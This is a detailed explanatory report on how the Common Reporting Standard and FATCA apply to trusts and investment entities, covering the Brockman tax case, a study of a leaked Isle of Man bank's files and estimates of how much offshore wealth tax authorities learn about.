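The quality of the trust's report also depends on the trust company, which works for the trust. If the company left Goran out, the bank in Mauritius would have no duty to notice.

The value in Farah's record can differ too. The bank reports the balance of the account it holds. If the Alder Trust also owned a house worth $2 million, the bank would still report $5 million, but the trust could report the total value of its property, $7 million. Under the CRS, a trust should use the value it calculates most often for any purpose, such as the figure in its yearly statements to the settlor. If it never recalculates the value of its property, it may use the value when it acquired it. A trust that did so could still report $5 million for Farah after its portfolio had doubled.

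The last row of the table assumes that the trust company's owners live in Jersey. According to the OECD's handbook, a trust that reports for itself has to look through a corporate trustee to the people who control it. If one of them lived in Ireland and owned half of the company, Ireland would receive a record linking her to the Alder Trust's $5 million, and another for each similar trust with the same trustee. Under the Hong Kong Inland Revenue Department's *Treatment of Trusts*, she would not be reported, because a trust looks through an entity only if the entity could be reportable, and a financial institution such as the trust company cannot be. This seems the better result, since her stake in the company gives her no claim on its clients' money.

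The two authorities also differ on whether a passive trust itself gets a record. Larkfield had one because it was tax resident in Ireland, but many trusts are not tax resident anywhere. The OECD's handbook does not treat such a trust as a reportable person, whereas a Hong Kong bank has to find out where the trust is effectively managed. For a trust that Jonas ran, that would probably be Jersey.

### Beneficiaries who receive nothing

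Ivo is reported differently under the two kinds of trust because he is a discretionary beneficiary. A trust that is a financial institution counts discretionary beneficiaries as account holders only in years when they receive something. A bank that looks through a passive trust normally reports them every year, but the CRS lets a country allow its banks to report them only for years in which the trust pays them.

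| Rule in the bank's country | Hanne's record | Ivo's record |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | Balance $5,000,000, income $150,000 | Balance $5,000,000, income $150,000 |
| Relaxed rule, amounts in the OECD's handbook | Balance $5,000,000, income $150,000 | None |
| Relaxed rule, amounts in Hong Kong | Balance $0, income $150,000 | None |

Hong Kong's zero balance is fairer to Hanne, who has no right to any of the capital. But the income reported is still what the account earned, so none of these records shows the $100,000.

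A bank that uses the relaxed rule must have a way to find out about payments to beneficiaries. For example, the OECD suggests requiring the trust or its trustee to notify the bank. The bank can see money leave the account, but it may not know who received it or why. So the bank depends partly on Jonas for information about Hanne, even though the trust is passive.

There is a reasonable case for leaving Ivo out, since he may never receive anything from the trust, and a record linking him to $5 million could lead to an inquiry into money he does not have. But a tax authority that does not know about the trust has no particular reason to ask about it later, when he might receive a payment that nobody reports.

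The rule would also be easy to get around if only direct payments counted. The trustee could pay Ivo's university and send him nothing. In an earlier edition of its answers, the OECD's *CRS-related Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the OECD explains that the following are indirect distributions to the person who benefits:

- tuition fees that the trust pays for someone;
- someone's loan that the trust repays;
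- a loan from the trust that is free of interest, below the market rate or on other terms that an unconnected lender would not offer;
- a loan to a beneficiary that the trust writes off, which counts in the year of the write-off.

If the trust paid $30,000 to Ivo's university, the payment would count as a distribution to him, and the trust would have to report him. The OECD has since moved this answer into its commentary on the amended CRS. The Tax Justice Network wanted anti-money-laundering rules on trusts to cover indirect beneficiaries too, such as people whose credit card bills a trust pays. This change would help banks most, since they use those rules to identify the people behind a passive trust.

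Suppose Hanne receives nothing in 2027. A trust that is a financial institution does not report her for that year. It reports her account as closed only if it has permanently excluded her from future payments. Otherwise, Norway would have a record for 2026 and none for 2027, and could not tell from that alone whether the trustee had paid her nothing or had failed to report a payment.

### When the trustee reports for the trust

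A trust has no staff, so in practice its trustee has to do any reporting. The CRS has a category for this, which practitioners call the trustee-documented trust. The trust becomes a non-reporting financial institution if its trustee is a reporting financial institution and reports everything the trust would have had to report, provided the reports reach all the countries concerned. The Jersey trust company could therefore report on the Alder Trust along with its other clients, and France, Croatia and Norway would receive the same information as before.

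Jonas could not use this arrangement if he hired a portfolio manager, because he is not a financial institution himself.

In New Zealand, if the trustee fails to carry out the checks or file the reports, the duty goes back to the trust, according to the tax authority's *The application of the Common Reporting Standard to corporate trustees* (Inland Revenue, 2019). When there is only one trustee, this probably changes little, since the trust can act only through that same trustee.

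When a trust has several trustees, it is less clear who must report. If the Alder Trust had one trustee in Jersey and another in New Zealand, it would be resident in both places and would have to report in both. It could avoid reporting twice if it were resident for tax in one of them and reported everything there. Each trustee should then be able to show that the reporting is taking place, so the New Zealand trustee cannot assume that it has been done in Jersey.

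Tax authorities need to know that such trusts exist before they can check any of this. Until recently, a British financial institution had to register with HMRC only if it had reportable accounts. A trust whose settlor, trustee and beneficiaries all lived in Britain therefore did not need to register, and HMRC might not have known that it classed itself as a financial institution. According to Mondaq's *Further transparency developments*, rules introduced in 2025 require these institutions to register even if they have no reportable accounts. This gives HMRC a list of trusts to check, including any that wrongly claim to have no foreign account holders.

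### Trustee companies owned by law and accounting firms

The Jersey trust company was easy to classify because it charged for managing investments. Many small trusts instead have a trustee company like the one in HMRC's example, whose owner, a law or accounting firm, collects the fee. Such a company may earn nothing itself, so it could seem to fail the income test for a type A investment entity. The trusts would then be passive, unless some other financial institution managed them.

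After firms and others asked about this, New Zealand's Inland Revenue decided that a fee counts if it pays for the trustee company's work, even if the client pays it to the firm. Its guidance works through five cases, and in each the firm owns the trustee company and receives any fee.

| Trust's income | What the trustee fee pays for | Is the trustee company a financial institution? | Is the trust a financial institution? |
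|---|---|---|---|
| All from shares and bonds | Managing the shares and bonds | Yes | Yes |
| All from shares and bonds | There is no fee | No | No, unless another financial institution manages it |
| Half from shares and bonds, half from rent | Half for the shares and bonds, half for the rental property | Yes | Yes |
| Half from shares and bonds, half from rent; an outside firm has discretion over the shares and bonds | 90% for the property and general administration, 10% for handling money | No | Yes, because of the outside firm |
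| None; the trust owns only a family home | General administration and the home | No | No |

Both mixed trusts earn exactly half of their income from securities, which is just enough to make them financial institutions. If rents rose slightly and pushed that share below half over the three-year period, both trusts would stop being financial institutions, and the bank would have to look through them.

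A trust can be a financial institution even if its trustee is not. In the case where an outside firm manages the securities, the trustee is the law firm's company, which does mainly property work and is not a financial institution. The trust still is, because it has a professional investment manager. Such a trust cannot be a trustee-documented trust, because its trustee is not a reporting financial institution. A trustee with no reporting duty of its own may therefore have to make sure that the trust reports.

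Inland Revenue argues that the definition of an investment entity follows the FATF's recommendations, which classify a firm by what it does. On this view, a company that manages portfolios is still an investment entity when another member of its group bills for the work. Inland Revenue also wanted to match other countries, and it cites HMRC's example and a nearly identical one from Hong Kong. The OECD has since confirmed for all countries using the standard that all payment for an entity's work counts, whoever receives it.

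Agreement between countries on how to classify a trust matters because a trust classified in two different ways may go unreported. Suppose a bank in London followed the British interpretation and classified a New Zealand trust as a financial institution, while the trustee considered the trust passive. Each would expect the other to report the people behind the trust, so neither would do so unless the bank applied New Zealand's interpretation.

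It is less obvious that the guidance gives tax authorities more information. It turns some trusts from passive entities into financial institutions, so a law firm's trustee company has to do work that a bank would otherwise do. Beneficiaries who receive nothing are also no longer reported. The firm probably knows the family better than the bank does, but it also has more reason to keep the client.

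It seems that a firm could change the class of a trust by not charging for the trustee company's services. Inland Revenue says that it looks at what a payment is for, whatever the invoice calls it, so a firm cannot change the class by moving the trustee fee into its charge for legal advice. New Zealand also has an anti-avoidance rule under which Inland Revenue could still treat the trustee company and its trusts as financial institutions if someone set up the arrangement to avoid that status.

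## Robert Brockman's companies registered as financial institutions

When the Alder Trust reports for itself, a professional trust company does the work, and that company is at least separate from Farah. According to American prosecutors, no such separate firm handled the tax reports on the offshore companies of Robert Brockman, a software executive. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice charged him with 39 counts, including tax evasion, wire fraud and money laundering, in the largest tax evasion case against an individual in the country's history.

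The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, reported that Brockman died in August 2022, aged 81, about six months before his trial was due to start. The charges were never tried and remain allegations. Two weeks after his death, the US Senate Finance Committee published its own investigation, *The Shell Bank Loophole*. The committee put the income he allegedly concealed at $2.7 billion.

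### The companies and their banks

In their law journal article *Closing the “Shell Bank” Loophole* (2023), Noked and Marcone set out the committee's findings and dispute several. By the committee's account, Brockman formed companies in at least nine jurisdictions, and four of the companies mattered most. Point Investments, in Bermuda, allegedly accounted for $2.3 billion of the hidden income. The other three, Edge Capital Investments, Cabot Global Investments and Framfield Assets, were in Nevis. The companies had accounts with Bermuda Commercial Bank and the Swiss banks Mirabaud and Syz, among others. Evatt Tamine, a Bermuda lawyer who worked for Brockman, and other associates signed for the accounts.

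FATCA requires foreign financial institutions to register with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which issues each one a Global Intermediary Identification Number (GIIN). When FATCA took effect in 2014, Brockman allegedly registered his companies as financial institutions and obtained numbers for them. The companies could then certify this status to their banks. The Swiss banks concluded that they did not have to find out whether an American owned the companies, and they reported neither the companies nor Brockman.

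### How the tax dispute ended

Brockman's death ended the criminal case, but the IRS still sought the tax it said he owed. By February 2022 it had made a $1.4 billion jeopardy assessment, which lets it demand tax immediately if it fears that the taxpayer is moving assets out of reach. Brockman, who argued that he was suffering from dementia, asked a federal court in Texas to cancel the assessment. The judge refused, finding "substantial evidence that Brockman engaged in tax fraud", according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Court OKs IRS' $1.4B jeopardy assessment in largest-ever tax fraud case*. But the judge only had to decide whether the assessment was reasonable in the circumstances, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

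A separate case in the US Tax Court ended in a settlement on 23 December 2025. The estate pays $456 million in back taxes and $294 million in penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Estate Settles Tax Fraud Case for $750 Million* (2025). The tax lawyer Jack Townsend notes in *Brockman Civil Case with Civil Fraud Penalties Settled* (2025) that these are civil fraud penalties and that the total excludes interest. He roughly estimates the interest at $782 million, which would bring the bill to more than $1.5 billion. The estate may therefore end up paying more than the IRS first assessed, although $750 million looks like about half of that assessment.

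The case ended in a settlement, not a finding after a trial, but the estate accepted penalties that American law reserves for fraud. It would have had little reason to do so if it had thought the IRS had no case.

### Why a bank stops at another financial institution

The rule that the Swiss banks relied on makes sense for ordinary banks. Suppose a small bank in Vienna buys foreign shares for 5,000 customers and keeps them in a single account with a large custodian in Luxembourg. The Vienna bank already identifies and reports those customers, whom the custodian has never met. If the custodian also had to report them, it would need the Vienna bank's files, and tax authorities would receive two records of the same shares. So the custodian doesn't have to look further once it has established that its customer is a financial institution. Under FATCA, if the account holder appears to be a foreign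 financial institution with a valid number, "no further review, identification, or reporting is required".

The Vienna bank has a licence and auditors, and its customers do not run it. A private investment company may have none of these safeguards. FATCA still required Point to report its owner. If Brockman owned and controlled Point, as the committee says, he was responsible for making sure Point reported him. An owner willing to do that would probably have declared the money on his tax return anyway.

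Noked and Marcone describe this as self-reporting in place of third-party reporting. Many economic studies have found that third-party reports are more reliable. A bank's report gives the tax office a figure that the taxpayer did not supply, which it can compare with his return. If he controls the company that makes the report, he supplies both figures.

Point had no lawful exemption from reporting its owner. The committee used the word "loophole", which usually means something legal that defeats the purpose of a law, but a company that fails to report its owner breaks the law. Noked and Marcone say this in a note and keep the word only because the committee used it. In an earlier article, Noked called the same thing a non-compliance opportunity. The committee's other term, "shell bank", can also mislead, because these companies were not banks and the term has a different meaning in American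 anti-money-laundering law.

A government can punish a company like Point under existing law, but it needs a way to find out that the company has not reported.

### What the registration could have hidden

Registration as financial institutions does not appear to have hidden the whole $2.7 billion. The largest deposits that the committee cites, at least $799 million that Mirabaud received for Point, date from 2010. Congress passed FATCA that year, but banks did not begin to apply it until July 2014. In 2010 no Swiss bank had a duty under FATCA to look for a company's American owner, so registration had no such duty to remove.

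The tax dispute also predates FATCA. Townsend mentions 2006 as one of the years for which the settlement imposes a fraud penalty. If Brockman hid income that year, he did it with offshore companies, associates who signed for him and banks that had nothing to report, the usual means of evading tax before the reforms.

The registration could have made a difference from mid-2014. FATCA required banks to flag accounts owned by Americans regardless of when they were opened, according to Accounting Today's *Offshore tax loophole helps Americans cheat IRS, Senate says*. If Point had been passive, Mirabaud would have had to look for the owners behind the old account. There was probably still a lot of money to find, since in October 2020 the US government went to court to seize up to $77.9 million in a Mirabaud account in the name of Edge Capital, according to Federal Tax Crimes' *Senate Press Release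 and Report on Offshore Evasion Through Shell Banks Skirting* (2022).

A report on such an account would have shown the balance and the year's income, but not the 2010 deposits or where the money came from. Still, the IRS would have had reason to ask about earlier years if it had seen tens of millions of dollars linked to a man who had declared no such account.

The Department of Justice was already investigating by 2018, and had given Tamine immunity in return for his help. A bank's report could therefore have been the first clue only between 2014 and 2018. On this evidence, registering the companies as financial institutions may have delayed the discovery by a few years, but it cannot explain how most of the money was hidden in the first place.

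Even if the Swiss banks had treated Point as passive, they would have reported Brockman only if they had his name on file. A former director of finance at Vista Equity Partners, the private equity firm in which Brockman had invested, told investigators that her supervisor had instructed her never to associate him with Point. If the banks had been given someone else's name, they would have reported the wrong person or no one.

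### What the banks had reason to know

A bank may not rely on a self-certification that it knows or has reason to know is incorrect or unreliable. The committee thought the size of the accounts raised the question of whether Mirabaud and Syz had reason to know that the accounts were linked to Brockman and to suspect that nobody had properly disclosed them to the IRS. The committee wrote that a bank with reason to know that an American owned the accounts would have had to report them.

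Noked and Marcone say this is a mistake, and they seem to be right. Under FATCA, a bank generally does not have to report the American owner of another financial institution, even if it knows who he is. If an employee at Mirabaud had read in a newspaper that Brockman owned Point, the bank would have had to report him on the committee's reading. Noked and Marcone's reading is that it still would not have had to, because reporting the owner was Point's job.

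They identify two situations in which the bank would have had to act:

- If it knew or had reason to know that the company was really passive, it would have had to report the controlling persons.
- If it knew or had reason to know that the company was neglecting its duties as a financial institution, it would have had to report the company itself as non-compliant.

Neither is likely to come up often. Many private investment companies meet the definition of a financial institution, and banks have no duty to check whether another institution files its reports.

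An IRS official told the committee that the "reason to know" standard was subjective and hard to prescribe. In a 2023 report on Credit Suisse, the committee asked the IRS to give Swiss banks examples of when they must act. Noked and Marcone think these examples could help with passive companies that give false information about their owners. They would do little about companies like Point, since the bank may know who the owner is and still have no duty to report him.

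### How the case came to light

The case against Brockman came from people who knew about the arrangement. The former Vista finance director gave investigators extensive information and filed a claim for an IRS whistleblower award. Tamine cooperated in return for immunity. Vista's chief executive, Robert Smith, admitted he had failed to report more than $200 million of his own partnership income. He avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay $139 million, give up $182 million in charitable deductions and help with the investigation of Brockman. The committee thought the scheme might have gone undetected without these people.

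Brockman's arrangement allegedly involved a lawyer, several signatories and the staff of a private equity firm. In other schemes, the tax evader may be the only person who knows that his company fails to report him. Noked and Marcone point out that he can use a lawyer to set up the company and a bank to hold its money without either of them knowing this. Whistleblowers are most likely to expose schemes with as many participants as Brockman's, so his may not be typical.

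### Weak enforcement or a bad definition

The committee blamed weak enforcement. It found that in eight jurisdictions linked to Brockman, the IRS had issued numbers to more than 128,000 entities, over 84,000 of them in the Cayman Islands. It called registration "shockingly easy" because the IRS almost always approves applications without meaningful investigation. IRS officials told the committee that they lacked the resources to check so many entities, and the agency had 40% fewer revenue agents than in 2011.

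These figures show how many entities the IRS would have to check, but they are very weak evidence of how many evade tax, because they include ordinary funds and other institutions that may report correctly. The committee described such entities only as "possible shell banks".

Noked and Marcone think the committee should have asked why there were so many financial institutions. By June 2023 about 440,000 had registered worldwide. They blame the type B definition, under which a private company with an outside portfolio manager can qualify as a financial institution.

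Noked and Marcone also show that Congress never required managed entities to be treated as financial institutions. The statute covers entities that take deposits, hold assets for others or are in the business of investing. The Treasury added managed entities in its regulations and in its agreements with other governments. It appeared to agree in the preamble to the regulations that passive, non-commercial investment vehicles should not count as financial institutions, but the "managed by" test includes many of them. Noked and Marcone found no evidence that the drafters had thought about the consequences.

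The drafters may have expected more reports if more entities had to make them. In theory they would have been right, because an investment entity has to report everyone with a stake in it, however small. If Larkfield had given a portfolio manager discretion over its shares, it would have had to report Clara's 15% and Daichi's 10%, which fell below the bank's threshold. Brazil and Japan would have learned about them if Larkfield had complied.

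The broad definition also raises compliance costs for honest owners. A family company with one portfolio has to learn the rules, collect the forms and file the reports, which its bank already does for thousands of customers.

More staff would be of limited help to the IRS, because a fund with no American investors may have nobody to report and so, like Point, file no reports. To tell the two apart, the IRS would have to find out who owned each entity, which FATCA was supposed to make financial institutions do.

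The committee made six recommendations, and Noked and Marcone object to each as a remedy for this problem. The last column compares them with what is known about Brockman.

| Committee's recommendation | Noked and Marcone's objection | Would it have helped with Brockman? |
|---|---|---|
| Require extra checks on large transfers into small, closely held institutions | The committee does not specify the checks, and they would not cover money already in the account | Not with the deposits of 2010, which came before banks applied FATCA |
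| Screen applications for IRS numbers more closely | The main failure comes later, when the company does not report its owner | Possibly, if the IRS had asked who owned Point |
| Strengthen the IRS whistleblower office | The owner may be the only person who knows | Yes; a whistleblower helped to expose him |
| Give the IRS more staff for complex audits of wealthy people | Checking hundreds of thousands of entities costs far more than changing the definition | Possibly, through an audit of his own tax returns |
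| Audit more foreign partnerships | The committee does not explain the connection, and a company can evade reporting without a partnership | Possibly, since he allegedly used them |
| Require more disclosure of large domestic accounts and align FATCA more closely with the CRS | The problem concerns foreign accounts, and the CRS has a similar definition | Probably not |

Some of these measures may be worthwhile for other reasons. The IRS had been auditing only 0.11% to 0.22% of partnership returns, so a wealthy person who hid income in a partnership ran little risk of being caught.

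Noked and Marcone have the better explanation of why the Swiss banks did not report Brockman. Their main remedy, a narrower definition of "financial institution", would have required Mirabaud to report him, but a larger IRS would not have.

Brockman's companies may not have met the definition of an investment entity, though, if a lawyer ran their investments himself and no financial institution had discretion over any of their assets. In that case the banks and the IRS accepted a false claim, and better checks might have caught it. Noked and Marcone reply that checks would achieve little while the definition is so easy to meet, because an evader whose company failed the test could change its arrangements until it passed. This seems a strong argument for changing the rule, but it leaves open whether Point met the definition.

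They accept that their remedy also needs some enforcement. Someone would still have to check that companies claiming to be financial institutions were regulated, and that banks had recorded the right owners.

### The same definition in the CRS

The CRS did not apply to Brockman's American tax affairs, but its definition of a financial institution closely follows FATCA's. Noked and Marcone give the example of a French tax evader who is the sole owner and director of a Cayman Islands company with an account in Singapore. If the company is a financial institution, the company he runs has to report him instead of the Singapore bank.

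The OECD has also interpreted the income test for type B entities broadly, by considering only the assets that a company holds directly. A company that owns blocks of flats and collects the rent does not meet the test, but a company that holds the same flats through a subsidiary meets it, because its own assets are shares. The British Virgin Islands instead looked at the underlying source of the income, and Noked and Marcone doubt that this is consistent with the OECD's answer. American guidance is less clear on this point.

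A false claim is also harder to catch under the CRS. A bank can look up a company's number on the IRS's public list, but countries that apply the CRS do not publish searchable lists. The Cayman Islands requires institutions to register but does not publish the list, and Hong Kong requires registration only of those with at least one reportable account. The Singapore bank therefore cannot independently check that the Cayman company has registered. Even if it could, registration would not prove that the company reported its owner.

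The exception for type B entities outside participating jurisdictions would not cover companies in Bermuda and St. Kitts and Nevis, the places Brockman allegedly used most, because both apply the CRS. A bank elsewhere would normally accept that a managed investment company there does its own reporting.

A company's home tax authority could easily compare the IRS's list of financial institutions with its own register, since it already has the data. A company usually claims the same class under FATCA and the CRS, so one that tells its bank it is a financial institution will often be on the IRS's list even if it has no American owner. Noked and Marcone knew of no authority that made this comparison in 2023. Britain's new requirement that every such institution register should make it easier there.

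It is hard to identify a later prosecution that centered on the same device. In a document for the Senate Budget Committee, the FACT Coalition, an American alliance that campaigns for financial transparency, describes more than $300 million in secret accounts at Credit Suisse and other institutions that whistleblowers exposed. It does not attribute the secrecy to companies registered as financial institutions. The lack of a clear second case is only weak evidence that the device is rare, because a company that does not report its owner may leave tax authorities nothing to follow. Bank records and tax data are a better guide to how much money people hold through such companies.

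## What a leaked bank and sixteen tax administrations show

Researchers can rarely see a bank's own records. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) uses the files of the Isle of Man branch of Cayman National Bank. A hacker copied the branch's servers, and the group Distributed Denial of Secrets published the contents in November 2019.

The bank was small. Its deposits peaked at about $200 million, or $400 million including investment accounts, and it had about 4,500 customers between 2007 and 2019. Excluding trusts, about half of the people behind its accounts lived in Britain.

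The files also contain the reports the staff drew up between 2015 and 2019 under FATCA, the CRS and an earlier agreement between the island and Britain. The researchers could therefore compare the money held at the bank with the money it reported, which a tax authority cannot do.

### Rebuilding the owners and the classes

The bank had readily available information on the owners of only about 60% of the companies. For the others, Bomare and Collin searched internal reports, incorporation papers and address lists, then Britain's public register of company owners, and finally newspapers and LinkedIn. In all, they identified owners for more than 85% of the companies.

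They classified the companies in a similar way, using the class the bank had recorded if there was one and otherwise judging from documents about the company's business and income. This classified about 62% of the companies. Most of the rest were customers early in the period, so the gap probably matters less for the CRS years they studied, 2016 to 2018.

The study left out trusts, although they made up 57% of the customers. Many of these trusts belonged to British retirement schemes whose tax treatment changed during the period for unrelated reasons. The study therefore cannot show how well the bank identified people like Farah and Hanne.

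The files have other limits too:

- The reports are working copies. Their format, their dates and the bank's correspondence with the island's regulator suggest that the bank sent them, but the researchers cannot prove it.
- If a customer gave the bank a false owner, the files contain the same false name.
- Investment entities had to report for themselves, and the files do not show whether they did.
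- The bank may have known things about a customer that do not appear in the files.

Bomare and Collin stress that their figures are estimates and that a missing report does not prove the bank broke the rules. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

### Who had to report the money

At the end of 2018, investment entities were responsible for reporting about 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held at the bank, in their own names or through companies. The same rule that the Swiss banks relied on in the Brockman case exempted the bank from reporting this money.

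The bank's own duty covered the remaining 19%. Of that, the bank reported about half, 32% fell outside the reports because of how the rules work, and the researchers could not explain the other 18%. The table below converts these shares of the bank's part into shares of the whole.

| What happened to the money | Share of the bank's part | Out of every $100 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| An investment entity had to report it | – | $81.00 |
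| The bank reported it | 50% | $9.50 |
| The rules exempted it | 32% | $6.10 |
| The bank seems not to have reported it, though the researchers think it was reportable | 18% | $3.40 |

The $81 covers both professional firms with many clients and private companies with a single owner, and Bomare and Collin do not separate the two. Some of these entities probably reported every owner correctly, so the figure is not an estimate of tax evasion.

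### Individuals and companies

At the end of 2018, customers who held accounts in their own names had about $15 million at the bank. Residents of countries to which the island sends reports held 55% of this money, and the bank reported 98% of that share, up from 89% in 2016.

Companies other than investment entities had about $35 million, and owners in those countries held 73% of it. The bank reported only about a third of this.

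| Company money with owners in reportable countries | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank reported it | 52% | 30% | 35% |
| An active company held it, and the bank had no country to report the company to | 15% | 48% | 27% |
| It was in an old account under the $250,000 threshold | 17% | 6% | 10% |
| No known reason for the missing report | 16% | 15% | 23% |

Active companies made up the largest exempt share in two of the three years. Most of these companies were incorporated on the Isle of Man, so the bank treated them as local, like the machine-tool importer resident in Mauritius. Some may have been real local businesses with owners in Britain. The researchers took a company's class from the bank's own records where they could, so if the bank had accepted a false claim to be active, the researchers would usually have accepted it too.

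The rows for 2018 add up to 95%. The rule that leaves out companies with no owner above 25% is one of several that explain the remaining 5%, so it seems to have mattered little at this bank. But the figures may understate its effect. Larkfield's whole $2 million would probably count as reported because the bank reported Ana and Bernd, even though Brazil and Japan received no report on Clara and Daichi.

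The shares also change a lot from year to year. In 2018 they cover only about $26 million, so a few customers moving large sums could explain much of the change. The shares are therefore weak evidence that active companies hide a quarter of the company money at banks in general.

The unexplained share has several possible causes. For example, the bank does not appear to have reported passive companies with Indian owners, even though the island exchanges data with India. This looks more like a mistake or a different reading of the rules than something individual customers arranged, but the files are not enough to be sure.

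Bomare and Collin also checked whether local residents were standing in for foreign owners. Isle of Man residents made up 43% of the individual customers. If foreign owners had started using residents as nominees, more residents should have opened accounts after the island announced its agreement with Britain, but Bomare and Collin found no such increase. This suggests that foreign owners did not recruit new nominees at this bank, but the check would not detect nominees who already had accounts there.

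### A mistake about the Cayman Islands

Bomare and Collin illustrate the exemption for active companies with a consultancy registered in the Cayman Islands. They write that its account would go unreported because the Cayman Islands do not participate in the CRS, but the Cayman Islands do participate. The OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) rates their legal framework for automatic exchange as "In Place" and their practice as "On Track".

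The consultancy's account might still go unreported for a different reason. The Isle of Man does not send records to some participating countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, typically because they have no income tax. The Cayman Islands have no income tax either. The mistake probably has little effect on the results, since only about 1% of the bank's company customers were Cayman companies.

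### Anywhere from 10% to 90%

How much of the wealth at this bank tax authorities learned about depends almost entirely on the reports the researchers couldn't see. If investment entities report a share *r* of what they should, the total coverage is:

coverage = 81% × *r* + 9.5%

The 9.5% is the part that the bank itself reported. Coverage would be about 90%, the figure Bomare and Collin give, if every investment entity complied fully (*r* = 1), and just under 10% if none complied at all.

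As a middle case, suppose investment entities reported at the same rate as the bank did for its own company customers. In 2018 the bank reported 35% of the company money and left 23% unreported for no known reason, so it reported about 60% of what the researchers thought it should have. At that rate, coverage would be 81% × 0.6 + 9.5%, or about 58%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because a professional trust company may be as careful as a bank, while an owner who runs his own company has little reason to report himself.

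By the same calculation, the bank could have achieved little by working harder. Reporting all the money in the unexplained group would have raised coverage by about three and a half percentage points, while raising the compliance of investment entities by ten points would add about eight. This explains why the researchers would rather make banks report every account they hold.

### Nine thousand institutions and eleven banks

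In 2021 the Isle of Man had 11 banks and 9,303 financial institutions reporting under the CRS, one for every nine of its roughly 84,000 residents. Bomare and Collin think investment entities make up a large share of these institutions. They also found that tax havens almost always have more financial institutions per head than their income would predict.

The figure of 9,303 is partly good news, because it means thousands of small institutions do file reports. But the island's authority can examine 11 banks closely every few years, and it cannot realistically do the same for 9,303 institutions. Some investment entities with money at a bank are in other countries and report to a different authority.

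### Accounts that closed before reporting began

If a customer closes an account before the first reporting year begins, nobody receives a report. Governments announced these agreements well before banks had to report under them, which gave customers time to act.

To see whether customers used this time, Bomare and Collin compared those whose countries had just joined an exchange agreement with those whose countries had not. They followed both groups from a year before each announcement to a year after. Companies with owners in the joining countries were about 10% more likely to have closed their accounts one quarter after the announcement.

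People with accounts in their own names were about 3% more likely than others to close them in the three months before reporting began, but they didn't rush to do so after the announcement.

The effect on companies was strongest after the agreement with Britain, weaker and less certain after countries joined the CRS, and absent for FATCA, since American owners were more likely than others to keep their accounts. Most of the accounts that British company owners closed were small.

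Given the timing, some customers probably left to avoid the reports. But the files don't show where the money went, and some owners may have brought it home and declared it. Others may have decided that a small account was no longer worth the extra paperwork.

After the announcements, the bank's number of individual customers from the joining countries fell relative to other countries. The number of company owners did not, so new ones must have replaced at least some of those who left. The researchers think this is because a company still offered some protection from reporting, which fits the 98% and 35% they found for 2018. They suggest requiring banks to report accounts that customers close in anticipation of a new agreement.

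### What sixteen countries received

One small bank in a tax haven may not be typical. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, asked 34 governments that receive the reports to share their data. Nineteen did not reply or refused. Those that refused usually thought the exchange agreements forbade sharing the data, although the researchers had asked only for totals.

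The figures for 16 countries come from published statistics, a freedom of information request in Britain and a research application in Germany. Together these countries received reports on $3.55 trillion, about 30% of the OECD's worldwide total for 2022. The figures date from 2018 to 2023, and the countries did not all supply the same details.

On average, entities hold only 3% of the accounts but 48% of the money. The 48% is a simple average for the seven countries that supplied the figure. Their shares range from 16% in South Africa to 82% in Denmark, so the average is at best a rough guide to any single country.

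The 48% also includes ordinary trading companies. In the five countries that could separate these from passive entities, passive entities held about a quarter of the money on average. Their share was higher in money reported by financial centres than in money reported by other countries, at 23% against 10% in reports to Germany and 24% against 20% in reports to Britain.

The 48% is not the share of foreign wealth that people keep behind companies. If Larkfield became an investment entity, its money would not appear in Spain's figures for entities. If it reported Ana properly, Spain would receive a record of an account held by an individual, because the account would be her own stake in Larkfield. If it reported nobody, Spain would receive nothing.

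### One account, several records

Adding up the records overstates the amount of money because of the full-balance rule. In 2022 Denmark's records added up to 772 billion kroner. After Boas and colleagues corrected for double counting, the total was 445 billion, 42% less.

For accounts held only by individuals, they divided the balance by the number of records. Accounts held by entities took more steps:

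1. If Denmark had a record for a passive entity and another for a person who controlled it, they dropped the entity's record.
2. If an entity had several controlling persons, they kept only those with a right to benefit from the money, such as owners and beneficiaries.
3. They divided the balance equally among the records that were left.

Suppose Larkfield were resident in Spain and Bernd lived there too. Spain would receive records of $2 million each for Larkfield, Ana and Bernd, or $6 million in total. The correction would drop Larkfield's record and give Ana and Bernd $1 million each. That total of $2 million is still more than their actual stakes of $800,000 and $700,000, which add up to $1.5 million, but it is much closer than $6 million.

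The correction works less well when the owners live in different countries. In the original example, Spain has one record for Ana and Germany has one for Bernd. Neither authority can see the other's record, so each counts the full $2 million. Trusts make this worse, because the five people connected to the Alder Trust live in five countries. Boas and colleagues acknowledge that they could not correct for owners who do not appear in the data.

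Only Denmark, Norway and Slovenia corrected their figures. Belgium, Canada, Germany and Spain said theirs are probably too high, and the others did not comment. The OECD's worldwide total of about EUR 12 trillion for 2022 is probably too high for the same reason.

### Comparing the reports with offshore wealth

The EU Tax Observatory estimates that households held $11.5 trillion in offshore financial centres in 2022. The OECD's total is close to this, but it includes double counting, accounts outside financial centres and the accounts of trading companies, so the similarity does not show that governments now know about nearly all offshore wealth.

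Boas and colleagues could remove the last two for five countries, and they compared what was left with the Observatory's estimates for each country. On average, the reports covered up to 70% of the estimated offshore wealth. When they applied the Danish correction for double counting to Britain, Germany and Spain as well, the average fell to 54%.

| Country | Coverage with the figures as supplied | Coverage with the Danish correction |
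|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 63% | 63% (already corrected) |
| Slovenia | 44% | 44% (already corrected) |
| Spain | 63% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 52% |
| Germany | More than 100% | 72% |

These figures are weak evidence on their own. The estimates of offshore wealth come indirectly from gaps in international investment statistics. Danish accounts may have more owners on average than German or Spanish ones, in which case the correction subtracts too much. A complete comparison would also have to include accounts that banks reported under FATCA.

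Even so, the shortfall of 30% to 46% fits the finding that much of the money at the Isle of Man bank depended on other institutions to report it. More encouragingly, Parrinello cites research using Danish tax data, which found that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax lost on money held offshore.

### Passive companies without a named owner

Boas and colleagues could check in two countries whether reports on accounts held by passive entities identified the people who benefit from the money. Denmark had this information for 60% of the accounts and the United Kingdom for 59%. Parrinello takes this to mean that tax authorities could match only about 60% of passive entities to their true owners.

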